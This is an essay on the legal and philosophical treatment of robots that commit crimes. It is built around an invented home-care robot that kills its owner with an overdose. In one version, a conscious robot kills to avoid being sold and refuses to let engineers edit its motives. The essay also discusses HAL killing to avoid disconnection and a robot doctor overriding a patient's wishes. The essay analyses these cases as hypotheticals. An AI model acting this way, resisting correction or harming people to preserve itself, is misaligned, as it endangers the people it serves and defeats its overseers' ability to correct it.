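# Confining, destroying or reprogramming a criminal robot, and when it should be treated like a human offender

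## A robot that kills, and the terms needed to judge it

Criminal law can treat people as offenders and, in many countries, companies too, but it has no way to treat a robot as one. Since at least the early 1980s, lawyers and philosophers have asked what a society should do if a future robot did something that would be a crime if a human did it. One obvious response is to destroy the robot, which here means scrapping its body and erasing every record from which its mind could be restarted. Another is to reprogram it, changing its values, motives, beliefs or memories directly through editing or further training, whereas a human offender would have to be persuaded by argument. A third is to confine it, leaving its mind unchanged but keeping it where it can do no more harm. Which response is right, and whether any of them counts as punishment, depends a good deal on what kind of thing the robot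 is.

### One death, three robots

In an invented case, an elderly man lives alone with a home-care robot that cooks, cleans and hands him his medicines. One evening the robot gives him ten times his usual dose of a sedative, and he dies in the night. The three versions that follow involve the same drug, dose and movement of the robot's arm, and a pathologist could not tell them apart.

In version A the robot feels nothing. A fault in its camera software made it misread the label on the bottle. This is a malfunction, meaning that the robot departed from what its makers intended, whether or not anyone is to blame.

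In version B the robot can suffer. It learns to avoid whatever has hurt or frightened it, roughly as a dog does. The old man who owned it had started threatening to shut it in the broom cupboard whenever it was slow. He made no threats while he was asleep, so the robot gave him more of what made him sleep. It cannot weigh reasons for and against an act, or understand the idea that killing him might be wrong.

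In version C the robot is conscious and understands what it is doing. The old man has decided to sell it. It does not want to go, and it kills him to stop the sale, knowing that killing is wrong. When the police ask whether engineers may change the motives behind the killing, it refuses.

Whether to destroy, reprogram or confine the robot in version A depends on money and the next owner's safety, because the robot has no view of the matter and nothing to lose. Engineers should fix the label reader, or scrap the robot if the repair costs more than the machine is worth. Locking it in a storeroom makes sense while they look for the fault, but not much longer.

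Version B is more like a dog that has bitten someone. Destroying it would end something that has good and bad experiences, and it may dread being shut in a storeroom. Retraining seems kinder if it doesn't hurt, but unlike changing the camera software, it would be done to a creature. Blame seems out of place, but threats might well change how the robot behaves, which gives some people a reason to treat it in a way that closely resembles punishment.

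In version C, destroying the robot begins to look like execution, and confining it like prison. Reprogramming it begins to look like replacing a human murderer's character against his will, which no court can do and many people would not want a court to do. Yet this offender came off a production line, and the edit that would make it safe might take an afternoon. Version C gives one person reason to say that the robot's refusal has to count for something, and another reason to find it absurd to guard a killer for decades when a remedy is available.

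The case is also easier than a real one would be, because we are told what is going on inside each robot, whereas a court would have to find out. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, remarked that it would be easy to write a program that demands its emancipation under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Similarly, a version A robot could say the same sentence that version C uses to refuse the engineers, and mean nothing by it.

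### Agents, patients and persons

The reactions to the three versions rest on a few distinctions that philosophers and lawyers have fairly standard words for. A *moral agent* is a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them, so that others can fairly blame it for what it does. A nurse who knows that an overdose kills, and who decides whether to give one, is a moral agent. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter for its own sake, so that others can wrong it, such as a newborn baby. "Patient" here means someone who is acted on, not someone who is ill. The foreword to *The Machine Question*, the proceedings of a symposium on the moral standing of machines, describes how moral philosophy at first considered only "other men" and gradually came to include foreigners, women and animals, which is a history of who counts as a moral patient.

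The baby shows that a being can be a patient without being an agent, and so does a pig. In 1386 a tribunal at Falaise, in France, sentenced a sow to be maimed and hanged for killing a child. *The art of losing*, a criminal lawyer's essay in the European Review of Books, contrasts this trial with the principle behind modern criminal law, that a court should convict only those who are morally culpable. On that principle it makes no sense to blame a pig, a child, a mentally ill person or Version B, but all of them can be hurt, and hurting them can be wrong.

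People in medieval Europe largely regarded children as little adults, and the law could punish them almost as fully as adults (Lehman-Wilzig, 2007). Later societies protected children better, partly by taking certain "rights" away from them. A group can therefore gain standing as moral patients while the law treats its members less and less as agents, so a single scale from appliance to citizen would misrepresent a robot's moral standing.

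It is harder to find an agent that is not a patient. A robot that understood moral reasons, acted on them or against them, and felt nothing might be one, though whether such a robot is possible is debatable, and none of the three versions describes it. Writers on criminal law treat agency and patiency as separate questions. *The Challenges of Human Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* discusses in separate sections whether a robot could someday be criminally liable and whether a robot could be the victim of a crime.

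*Consciousness* is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the conscious being. A person tasting coffee has an experience, but as far as anyone can tell, the machine that brewed it does not. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a thorn in a dog's paw. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless when discussing dogs and people, since they have both. The difference could matter for robots, because one can at least imagine a machine that experiences colours and voices but never finds anything pleasant or unpleasant. Version B is sentient and therefore also conscious. Version C is conscious, and it killed to avoid a sale, which suggests that it minded the prospect. But it could have wanted to avoid the sale without feeling bad about it, so the story does not establish that version C can suffer.

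A *person* here means a being with the moral standing of a normal adult human. A person need not be human, although Solum records the objection that our whole idea of a person comes from human life, since nobody has ever met a person of another kind.

A *legal person* is a subject of legal rights and duties, a definition Solum takes from the American jurist John Chipman Gray. The usual example is a company. Chopra and White, who write on the legal status of software agents, add that a legal person can typically sue, be sued and hold property in its own name, though companies and children may need someone to act for them. The category has been broad enough to include, among Solum's examples, Roman temples and medieval church buildings that had legal rights, ships that a court could find "guilty" under maritime law, and an Indian family idol for which an appeal court appointed a lawyer when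 relatives quarrelled over its custody.

Legal personhood did not make the temple or the idol a moral patient. Solum states that neither status implies the other. Companies in the United States, for example, have a constitutional right to free speech, but it does not follow that they have an equivalent moral right. A legislature could make version A a legal person, and the robot would feel no more than it did before. There may be practical reasons for giving a robot legal personhood. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) discusses one, which is that there would be someone to blame when things go wrong.

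*Punishment*, finally, is a burden that an authority deliberately imposes on someone for a wrong, and that expresses condemnation of that wrong. A prison sentence for theft is punishment. Quarantine can take away just as much freedom, but it is not punishment because it expresses no condemnation. By this definition, locking version A in a storeroom is not punishment, whatever the dead man's family may feel about it. Locking up version C could be, depending on the authority's reasons.

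### Where the law stands, and how the question arose

No court today would put any of the three robots on trial. Freitas (1985), in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, described robots as inanimate property without rights or duties, and therefore unable to commit a felony. If a computer forged cheques using false data from human accomplices, prosecutors would charge the accomplices. Michalski (2018), in *How to Sue a Robot*, gave a similar account of civil claims, in which robots are property that nobody can sue, so an injured person has to find another defendant.

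That defendant is usually the maker, the owner or the user. Freitas describes a one-ton mobile robot from Litton Industries that killed a warehouse worker in 1979; the family sued Litton and won ten million dollars. Solum also points to product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective goods. Any criminal charges would be brought against a human or a company, for instance an engineer who knew about the faulty label reader and shipped it anyway.

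These rules give an odd result for the home-care robot. The owner is the victim, so the robot passes to his heirs with the rest of his property. Once the police no longer need it as evidence, the heirs could presumably repair it, sell it or have it crushed, as freely in version C as in version A. Version B's capacity for pain would not obviously restrain them either. Freitas thought legislatures would probably need "cruelty to robots" statutes one day.

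In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots. The Commission did not mention the idea in its April 2018 paper on artificial intelligence, as Pagallo (2018) noted in *Apples, oranges, robots*.

Scholars were asking about robot crime before that proposal. In December 1981 Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, asked how the law should treat "humanoid" criminality and which existing legal categories might serve as a foundation for future rules. That same month the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, had pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him to death. In 1992 Solum asked whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person, first as a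 trustee managing other people's money and then as a claimant of constitutional rights. He also asked how anyone could punish a program, which cannot be jailed, and whether turning it off would count as punishment. The philosopher Daniel Dennett opened his essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) with the newspaper clipping about the Akashi death. He asked whether HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was guilty of murder, and so whether a machine could have the guilty mind that the law requires. When the essay was republished in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, David Stork used his introduction to add the converse question of whether it would be ethical to disconnect a conversational robot from the bedside of a lonely old person. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, asked whether the growing intelligence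 of such systems subjects them to legal control like any other legal entity. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal* he asked more directly whether society can impose criminal liability on robots. The literature has since grown large enough that Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral thesis for the universities of Florence and Maastricht, could sort its authors into expansionists, moderates and sceptics. She began by asking whether criminal law should be concerned at all when something goes wrong with an artificial intelligence system.

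## When a robot's harmful act is a fault and when it is a crime

When the robot in version C killed the old man with an overdose, it malfunctioned, because its makers intended nothing like that. The killing may also have been a crime, so calling it a malfunction does not settle whether the robot is guilty. To decide that, an investigator has to find out how the robot came to give the overdose.

### Four routes to the same overdose

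Something in the robot may be broken. In version A, only the label reader failed, and the robot was trying to give the usual dose.

A robot may also work exactly as its makers built it but cause harm because the design is flawed. Suppose they had instructed it to give another dose whenever the patient was awake after midnight, and nobody had thought to set a maximum. Technicians would find that the robot met its specification, so it did not malfunction in the sense used here, although the result would horrify the people who wrote the instruction.

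A robot can also learn behavior its makers never wanted. Nobody taught version B to sedate people who threaten it. It learned to do this by avoiding whatever had frightened it before. A robot without feelings might learn to do the same if it were rewarded for every quiet night.

Version C took the remaining route. It understood the reasons against killing and killed anyway.

In *Guilty Robots?* (2018), the criminal lawyers Simmler and Markwalder instead sort the cases by what the programmers did. Someone may have programmed the robot to commit the crime, programmed it badly, or decided in advance whom it should sacrifice in a dilemma, as when a car runs over one child to save two others. In the cases that interest them most, the robot has come to act in ways that still depend on its programming but that nobody can trace back to a single programming step. Versions B and C both belong in this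 last group and would look much alike to the programmers, but they differ greatly on the question of guilt.

Investigators may be able to tell a fault from a crime by rerunning the act, if a full record of the robot's mind survives from just before it. They can start copies from that record and change one thing at a time, whereas a court trying a human has only one run of events to go on. If a copy with a working label reader measures out the normal dose, the cause was a broken part. If every robot of the same model gives the overdose in the same circumstances, with all its parts in order, investigators should check the specification. In version B, they would look for doses that rose after each threat and check whether a copy that never hears a threat leaves the bottle alone.

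Separating B from C is harder. Both respond to incentives, so it proves little that version C would have spared the old man if he had called off the sale. Hiding the empty bottle would also be weak evidence, since it shows only that the robot expected trouble. Better evidence would be that the robot sometimes refrains from harming people when it would benefit from the harm and nobody would find out, or that it holds itself to a standard it applies to other robots. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, count among the elements of moral competence a system of norms and a vocabulary for judging and talking about them. A robot with no such vocabulary would probably not be a moral agent, but a robot that has one may have picked it up from human writing. Rerunning version C also means repeatedly waking a conscious being on the night it killed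 someone, a moral objection that doesn't apply to rerunning version A.

### The elements of a crime, and Hallevy's three models

Criminal lawyers divide most offences into an act element (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*, or guilty mind). The act element covers what the defendant did, or failed to do when he had a duty to act, together with any result the offence requires, such as a death. The act must be voluntary, so a man does not commit it if someone else seizes his arm and swings it into a bystander. The mental element is usually intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knowingly runs an unjustified risk, and a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. None of these requires emotion. Dennett points out that a murderer is no less guilty for being cold-blooded, and that the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek*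 could have a guilty mind in the full legal sense.

Hallevy proposed three models for applying the act and mental elements of a crime to artificial intelligence. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the New South Wales bar's journal, Bar News, describes their common aim as identifying when an AI system's conduct satisfies both elements.

In Hallevy's *perpetration-via-another* model, the robot is a tool and the person behind it commits the crime. He writes that while people used robots as mere tools, there was no real difference between a robot and a screwdriver. If a greedy nephew had programmed the home-care robot to give ten times the dose, he would be the murderer. Lawyers call a person used in this way, such as a child whom a thief sends through a window, an "innocent agent". The model fits versions A and B well, but it would fit version C less well, because a robot that understood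 the nephew's plan and went along with it would no longer be innocent.

The *natural-probable-consequence* model covers harm that no human wanted but that somebody should have foreseen. The makers who set no maximum dose are obvious candidates for liability. For version B, a prosecutor would have to show that they should have expected a robot that learns from fear to act against the person who frightens it. Machine learning makes this difficult to prove. *The Challenges of Human Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* considers what to do when nobody can reconstruct the path from the original algorithm to the robot's conduct. One answer is to treat merely exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot as negligent. The chapter suggests that this might be reasonable when such robots first come on the market but is doubtful as a permanent rule, because very strict standards of care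 would also keep useful robots away from people who need them.

Under the *direct liability* model the robot itself satisfies both elements. Trying this on the three versions gives a mixed result.

Version A gave the dose, so a lawyer might concede that it committed the act. But it mistook the overdose for the usual dose. A nurse who relied on a misprinted label would not have intended to give an overdose or known that she was giving one, and the robot can hardly be judged more harshly than the nurse. Negligence doesn't help the prosecutor either, because it requires a defendant who could have taken more care, and version A used the only label reader it had.

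Version B is a harder case. If simple beliefs and aims are enough, it had the relevant ones, because it expected that more of the drug would keep the old man asleep and gave him more for that purpose. It had no thought of killing him, so a murder charge would fail. But drugging someone without his consent to keep him asleep is a crime in many countries, and on paper version B meets every element, as would a dog that did the same thing for the same purpose. For human defendants, separate rules on capacity prevent this kind of result. A six-year-old can intend to hit his sister, but in most countries no court can convict him. Without a similar rule for robots, direct liability would apply to robots that hardly anyone thinks blameworthy.

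Version C's act meets the elements of murder, because it intended to kill, knew that the dose would be lethal and knew that killing was wrong.

Hallevy seems to have been uneasy about where this leads. In the preface to his book, he allows that perhaps no criminal liability should fall on technological systems yet, but he calls such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change. Readers who trust those definitions will accept robot defendants, while those who find it absurd to prosecute version B will conclude that the definitions leave something out. The second conclusion seems better, since the definitions work for human beings only with the help of the rules on capacity.

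The bar journal's article also cites the prosecution of companies, which are not biological either, as a precedent. The parallel is weaker than it looks because courts have commonly found a company's guilty mind in the people who run it, and version C has no director whose state of mind could stand in for its own. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) observe in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that human groups always remain under the control of their members, whereas a robot at some point begins to act without continuous human control.

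### What a guilty robot would need

Ying Hu, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, offers one account of what is missing. *Robot Criminals* (Hu, 2019) would hold a robot criminally liable only if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons for them. Versions A and B make no moral decisions. Version C does, and presumably it could explain them. Hu does not require consciousness, and says that robots of this kind look much more plausible as moral agents on a less human-centred account of moral agency. Hu also sees a conviction as censure of wrongful conduct, and it's hard to censure a thing that cannot answer. This helps explain why the robot must be able to communicate its reasons, even though a human murderer who stays silent is still a murderer. Convicting the robot would not excuse its makers, trainers or owners, though in some cases no human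 may be sufficiently at fault.

*Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu, 2018) describes a robot doctor that weighs the costs and benefits of each procedure to do the most good for its patients. It calculates that resuscitating a dying man named John would give him a 0.1% chance of living another week, and it deliberately lets him die, although he and his family had asked for resuscitation. This could be a bad design that worked as its makers built it, or a wrong committed by the robot. If the robot can only add up benefits and cannot treat John's wishes as a reason, it is a badly designed machine. If it understood that the decision belonged to John and overrode him, the wrong starts to look like the robot's own.

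Dennett asks for something more specific than the ability to give reasons. His first example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He calls it an intentional system, meaning that people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. It deserves the credit for the win, since its designers could not have found the moves. But nobody could blame it for anything, because nothing it can do on a chessboard is a misdeed and cheating is not among the options it calculates.

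HAL, by contrast, is a higher-order intentional system, meaning it has beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. It remarks, for instance, that it cannot get rid of a suspicion about the mission. Dennett thinks moral responsibility requires this capacity, and notes that the ability to deceive others and oneself comes with it. To be morally responsible, HAL would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it does to people. Dennett thinks a modicum of this knowledge is enough, since plenty of people are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's place and we still blame them.

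HAL might still have an excuse. Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress, and duress is the strongest defence of the three. The astronaut Dave had decided to disconnect HAL. In Dennett's view this would have been assault rather than murder, because HAL's memory units would have stayed intact and someone could have put them back. But HAL may not have known that, and if it believed disconnection meant death, it could plead something close to self-defence.

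Version C could also plead self-defence, but with less success, because the old man wanted to sell it and a sale would not destroy it. The plea would be stronger if version C believed, on some evidence, that the buyer meant to wipe its memory. Even then, self-defence normally requires an imminent threat, and the old man was asleep.

Simmler and Markwalder argue that blameworthiness is inherently a social construction. On the traditional view, which they trace to the lawyers Gless, Silverman and Weigend, a robot cannot be guilty because people do not conceive of it as a moral agent and because it cannot understand what punishment is. Simmler and Markwalder reply that such conceptions can change. They compare the robot's momentum to free will. We may well assume that something caused a person's act, yet we attribute the act to the person because we cannot trace the exact process. We are in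 a similar position with a robot whose behaviour nobody can trace. They add that culpability follows social meaning and serves a function, so people would first have to see robots as suitable bearers of responsibility. They think a guilty robot may be neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future.

This explains how robots might come to count as guilty, but it is less help in deciding whether they should. The tribunal at Falaise regarded a sow as a suitable defendant, and if guilt depended only on social ascription, the sow was guilty. Simmler and Markwalder could answer that hanging a sow serves no purpose that criminal law now has, but then guilt would depend mostly on that purpose and not on ascription. The comparison with free will also has a strange consequence. If engineers became good enough at tracing version C's decision through its learned settings, there would be less reason to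 treat the killing as its own, even though version C would be no different.

### Whether the robot really knows and intends anything

Guilt usually requires knowledge or intention, and some critics argue that robots have neither. In their view, a robot has only internal states that play the same role in producing its behaviour, so it cannot be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge or intention. The most disputable step is the claim that having states that play this role is not the same as knowing or intending. Its best-known support is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for handling the symbols. Searle used it to argue against the idea that computers understand, and Hakli and Mäkelä mention that later writers have used it to argue against robot responsibility.

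Dennett's example of Deep Blue playing chess partly answers the critic who says that a robot has no real intentions. Deep Blue captured a stray pawn while its own king was under fierce attack, because it alone had worked out that this was safe. It is hard to explain the move without crediting the machine with a purpose. Dennett thinks that such skeletal beliefs and desires are not quite enough for a guilty mind, because they lack range and self-reflection, but a better machine could have both. Courts also can't observe a human defendant's intention directly, so they infer it from what he said, did and prepared. The critic can answer that human beings share the same kind of brain and life, which gives a jury a further reason to believe that a human defendant's intention is real. That seems fair, but it makes a robot's intention harder to prove without showing that the robot has none.

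The philosophers disagree more sharply about existing systems. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that present AI systems have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. The thesis defends this both on the view that having a belief depends on how well the belief explains one's behaviour and on the view that it requires the right kind of internal representation. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, assume instead that many existing systems are already agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they have states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. Minimal agency wouldn't make anyone guilty, since toddlers and many animals have it too. But if Semler is right, today's systems do not even reach version B.

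### Whether the robot's motives are its own

Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers in Helsinki, grant the robot nearly everything. Let it be conscious and emotional, they say, and able to reflect critically on its values. They still doubt that it would be responsible, because of how it came to be that way. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if it is autonomous, which means that it governs itself.
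2. An agent does not govern itself through a motive that it cannot shed, unless it arranged this itself.
3. Every robot has some motive that its makers built in. Without an objective it would do nothing, and it would not even learn.
4. The robot cannot shed that motive and did not arrange to have it.

The robot is therefore not fully responsible for whatever it does out of that motive, including anything it later learns while pursuing it.

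The philosopher Alfred Mele supports the second premise with a story. Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Ann's values to Beth and remove the values that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new life. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, yet Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, examining a robot's present mind could not show that it is responsible, because its history matters too. Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to lose, but Mele addresses this by imagining a devil who creates an agent with motives it cannot shed, and he counts those motives as compelled too.

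The usual reply is that people do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this and answer that outside causes undermine autonomy only when they resemble manipulation. But they also accept that the source of a compelled motive need not be an agent, so evolution could be such a source. People are born with hunger, fear and a need for attachment, which nobody chose and few can shed. If a man kills out of jealousy, no court excuses him because his need for attachment was innate, so it is not obvious why a built-in objective should excuse a robot.

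The fourth premise may also fail for some robots. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows sick of killing and ends up a peace activist. They wonder whether we could even imagine this story about a robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* assumes we can, at least up to a point, because it expects future robots to have some capacity to form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values. A robot need not have chosen every value that guides these revisions, since the mercenary presumably changed his mind with the help of sympathies he had not chosen.

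An idea in Dennett's essay conflicts more directly with Mele's view. Suppose programmers wrote an entire false life history into a machine, so that it had exactly the capacities and dispositions of someone who had really lived that life. Dennett says that the two would deserve the same moral standing. Mele holds that two identical minds can differ in responsibility, which Dennett seems to deny. Much of the dispute about installed motives depends on which view one finds more believable.

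A court might be able to divide the blame between a robot and its makers. Suppose the makers had installed in version C a wish to kill anyone who tried to sell it. The robot would then resemble the brainwashed assassin of *The Manchurian Candidate*, Dennett's example of someone excused by brainwashing, and most of the blame would belong to the makers. Now suppose they had installed only a general liking for familiar people and places, and the robot had decided on murder itself. The installed motive would then excuse it about as much as homesickness would excuse a human killer. The objection is strongest when the installed motive is close to the crime, and it looks more like a reason to reduce the robot's blame than to rule out its guilt entirely. Hakli and Mäkelä describe their paper as diagnostic, an attempt to support a common intuition. A later version, *Moral Responsibility of Robots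 and Hybrid Agents* (2019), keeps the argument and also asks whether a human and a robot together could form an agent that bears responsibility.

### Blame without consciousness

The remaining objection concerns a variant of version C that reasons the same way, refuses to go and kills the old man, but has no consciousness and so feels nothing. According to the objection, blaming this robot is a mistake because blame is fitting only for moral agents, and moral agency requires consciousness. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, an article on ethics and artificial intelligence in criminal law, says that this is the standard legal view and that it rules out criminal responsibility for robots for the foreseeable future.

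The argument depends on the claim that moral agency requires consciousness. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, as summarised by Hakli and Mäkelä, supports this claim by arguing that understanding moral wrong partly consists in having certain justified moral feelings. A being without feelings could therefore recite the rule against killing and miss its point. Lawyers may also have in mind cases such as sleepwalking, in which a person who lacks consciousness goes free, but these cases don't show that the lack of experience is what excuses him. A sleepwalker also lacks ordinary control of what he is doing and ordinary knowledge of where he is, both of which the unfeeling robot would have.

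Semler's thesis argues that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent without consciousness. Present systems fail to qualify for other reasons, including that they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons. Semler also separates agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for those actions. A being might therefore do wrong without being responsible for it, which would leave nobody to convict. The thesis concedes that unconscious agents would differ from human ones in ways that matter morally, and could not play certain roles in the moral community. It is an open question whether the role of convicted criminal is one of them.

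Altehenger and Menges argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems, because blaming them can have useful effects, though other reasons may outweigh it. They treat whether such systems are blameworthy as a separate question, and say that it could make sense to blame a system that is not. Their argument is not enough for a criminal conviction. A court that convicts a defendant declares that the defendant deserves condemnation, so it must find the defendant blameworthy, and the useful effects of blame don't establish that.

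### The insane and the psychopathic

The law on insanity already excuses some human defendants whose minds were not working properly. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843 and many other countries adopted, a defendant has a defence if a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Version B knew neither that it was killing someone nor that killing is wrong. Its ignorance did not come from a disease, so it is closer to a small child than to an insane adult, but the excuse is similar.

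Version C is a harder case. Dennett suggests that HAL might have suffered something like an emotional breakdown, caused by a blown fuse, a chip disordered by cosmic rays, or slow drift under the strain of the mission, and that such a diagnosis should reduce its responsibility as it would a human's. Version C's lawyer would look for a similar cause and find one, because some difference in learned settings must separate version C from the thousands of robots of the same model that have never hurt anyone. But if every departure from what the makers intended counted as a disease, every robot that committed a crime would be excused as insane. The test therefore has to be how the difference affected the robot. For the related excuse of brainwashing, Dennett asks whether the agent can still think for itself, meaning that good reasons and new evidence can still change its mind. The same question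 works here. Version C would have an excuse if a damaged chip had left it unable to respond to any argument about the sale, but not if a setting had made it value its home above the old man's life.

Psychopaths are probably the humans who most resemble version C's unfeeling twin. A psychopath can usually explain that killing is wrong and that people will condemn him for it, but he feels little guilt or sympathy. Courts generally convict him. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, even excludes from its definition of mental disease any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Philosophers are less sure that psychopaths are blameworthy, and Altehenger and Menges list them, along with toddlers and many animals, among the beings whose blameworthiness seems at least an open question.

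If the courts are right, a robot cannot escape conviction merely because it feels nothing for its victim. The doubters' case is that a psychopath knows people call killing wrong but doesn't see that as a reason to stop. The unfeeling robot may be in the same position, and so may the conscious version C. C knew that killing was wrong, but we can't tell from the story whether it cared.

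## Whether punishing a robot would achieve anything

A court that convicted version C of murdering the old man would still need a reason to punish the robot. Lawyers usually give five reasons for punishing people: to give offenders what they deserve (retribution), to discourage them or others from further crimes (deterrence), to make them unable to commit more crimes (incapacitation), to change them so that they no longer want to (rehabilitation), and to express society's condemnation of what they did. A few years in prison can do a little of each, so a judge seldom has to choose among them. A judge sentencing a robot might have to, because a measure that served one aim might do nothing for the others.

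### Sentences for robots

Hallevy, whose models of liability would let a court convict a robot, also thinks that courts could adapt the usual sentences. He asks what a sentence does to a human being, then looks for a measure that would do much the same to an artificial intelligence. The death penalty would become deletion of the software, and prison would become a fixed period out of use. Community service would become work for the public good, as would a fine if the robot had no money. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, mentions two legal scholars who have criticised these proposals, Rachel Charney and S. M. Solaiman. Charney considers them poorly thought out.

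Time out of use is a poor substitute for prison. A person imprisoned for a year loses part of a short life, along with his job and perhaps his marriage. If someone switches version C off for a year, it doesn't experience the time or age, and it wakes up with the same motives. A year switched on in a locked room would be closer to prison, provided that version C can be bored or lonely. Version A already does housework all day, so sentencing it to community service doing housework in a hospice would burden only its owner. A sentence is a burden to a robot only if the robot has something to lose, and the one thing we know version C wants to keep is its place in the old man's house.

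### What a robot would have to be like

Retribution requires an offender who deserves a burden and can bear one. Version A meets neither condition. Version B can suffer, but it can't deserve to, because it didn't know it was doing wrong. If version C is guilty, it deserves a burden, but it's unclear whether anything a court could do to it would count as one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument The Gradient discusses, accepts that an advanced robot may have desires that we could frustrate by restricting its liberty or destroying it. But he says this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in such a way that we would feel we had committed a serious wrong if it turned out to be innocent.

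Requiring a robot to feel its punishment may be asking too much. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, on which punishment must involve pain or "other consequences normally considered unpleasant". The word "normally" allows a sentence to count as punishment even when the offender welcomes it. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to be convicted and imprisoned to further his political cause, and his sentence was still a punishment. Version C wanted to stay in the house, and a sentence that kept it out would defeat that wish even if the robot felt nothing.

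Abbott and Sarch also consider whether a robot with no wishes could have interests, as a plant might. Joel Feinberg held that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that living things do well or badly by the standard of their own characteristic functions. A robot has functions too, so on Foot's view it might make sense to speak of punishing version A. But this wouldn't give anyone a retributive reason to do it, just as an oak's interest in growing doesn't give anyone a retributive reason to punish it for falling on a car.

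Punishment deters only those who can foresee it and want to avoid it. No penal code would have stopped version A from giving the overdose, because it mistook the overdose for the usual dose. Version B learns from whatever hurts it, but if it learns as a dog does, the hurt has to come soon after the act, and a trial takes months. It also could not learn from another robot's trial. Peter Asaro, whom Abbott and Sarch quote, argues that deterrence works only on agents who can recognise that their own choices resemble those for which others have been punished. Frightening version B would also be reckless, because it learned from the old man's threats to sedate the person who made them.

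Version C could be deterred by reading about another robot's sentence if it cared about avoiding the same punishment. Its makers could ensure that it cared by building in a dread of punishment, but Ungless and colleagues note that this would raise the problem of artificial suffering. The makers would have created a being that can suffer, partly so that threats of punishment would work on it.

Abbott and Sarch suggest that programming a robot to adapt its behaviour after a conviction may work less well than programming it to obey the law in the first place, although that is harder when the law is vague. Engineers can fairly easily make a car that stops at every red light, but making one that stops except in unspecified emergencies is harder. Court orders pose a similar problem. A judge can order a company to stop doing something and hold it in contempt if it carries on, but Lemley and Casey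 (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, warn that ordering a robot to abstain from something will often be far from trivial, and that ordering it to take a particular action may be harder still.

Incapacitation does not depend on the offender's mental capacities. A locked storeroom would stop all three versions equally well, and confinement there, like quarantine, need not be a punishment. But unlike a human prisoner, a robot may share the learned settings that led to the killing with thousands of others, and locking it up does nothing about them. If every robot of version B's model would learn the same lesson from a threatening owner, the public will not be safe until the maker changes the model.

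Rehabilitation makes most sense for a robot that can improve by understanding what it did. The Gradient's article describes how this might work without pain. Its example is a future military robot that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are waving white flags. The robot has an internal state called "machine guilt", which represents that it did wrong and how seriously, and causes it to revise its view of what it may do. Human offenders may need the pain of guilt to improve, but the article argues that it is better if the robot can improve without pain. Treatment that does no harm may not strictly be punishment, so the article calls it "punishment*", which means disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation.

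The argument works better for disabling a robot than for destroying it, since a destroyed robot learns nothing, even if other robots learn from its destruction. But it is unclear what disabling would add, because a robot that revises its conduct in response to criticism could do so as soon as someone criticised it. From the sanction it would learn, at most, how seriously people took the matter.

Punishment would do little for the three home-care robots. Version A needs a new label reader. A patient trainer might change version B's habits, but that would be like training a difficult dog. Version C already knew that killing was wrong. It would have to start caring about that, and nobody knows whether a sentence could make it care, since prisons don't reliably do this even with people.

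Condemnation is partly addressed to the offender, who has to be able to understand it. Of the three robots, only version C could understand it. But condemnation is also addressed to the public. If a judge denounced version A in front of the dead man's family, they might take comfort from it even though the robot understood nothing. Anyone who values that comfort has a reason to carry out the formalities of punishing a machine that cannot be guilty, and some legal scholars have taken that reason seriously.

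### The case that Abbott and Sarch build and reject

Abbott and Sarch, who teach law at the University of Surrey, make a case for punishing AI and then decide against it. They leave out conscious machines with human-like minds, so their argument applies directly to version A and to cleverer robots that also feel nothing. In a footnote that would apply to version B, they add that things would be different if AI systems could feel pleasure and pain, as many animals can, because it would seem unfair to make them suffer greatly just to deter others.

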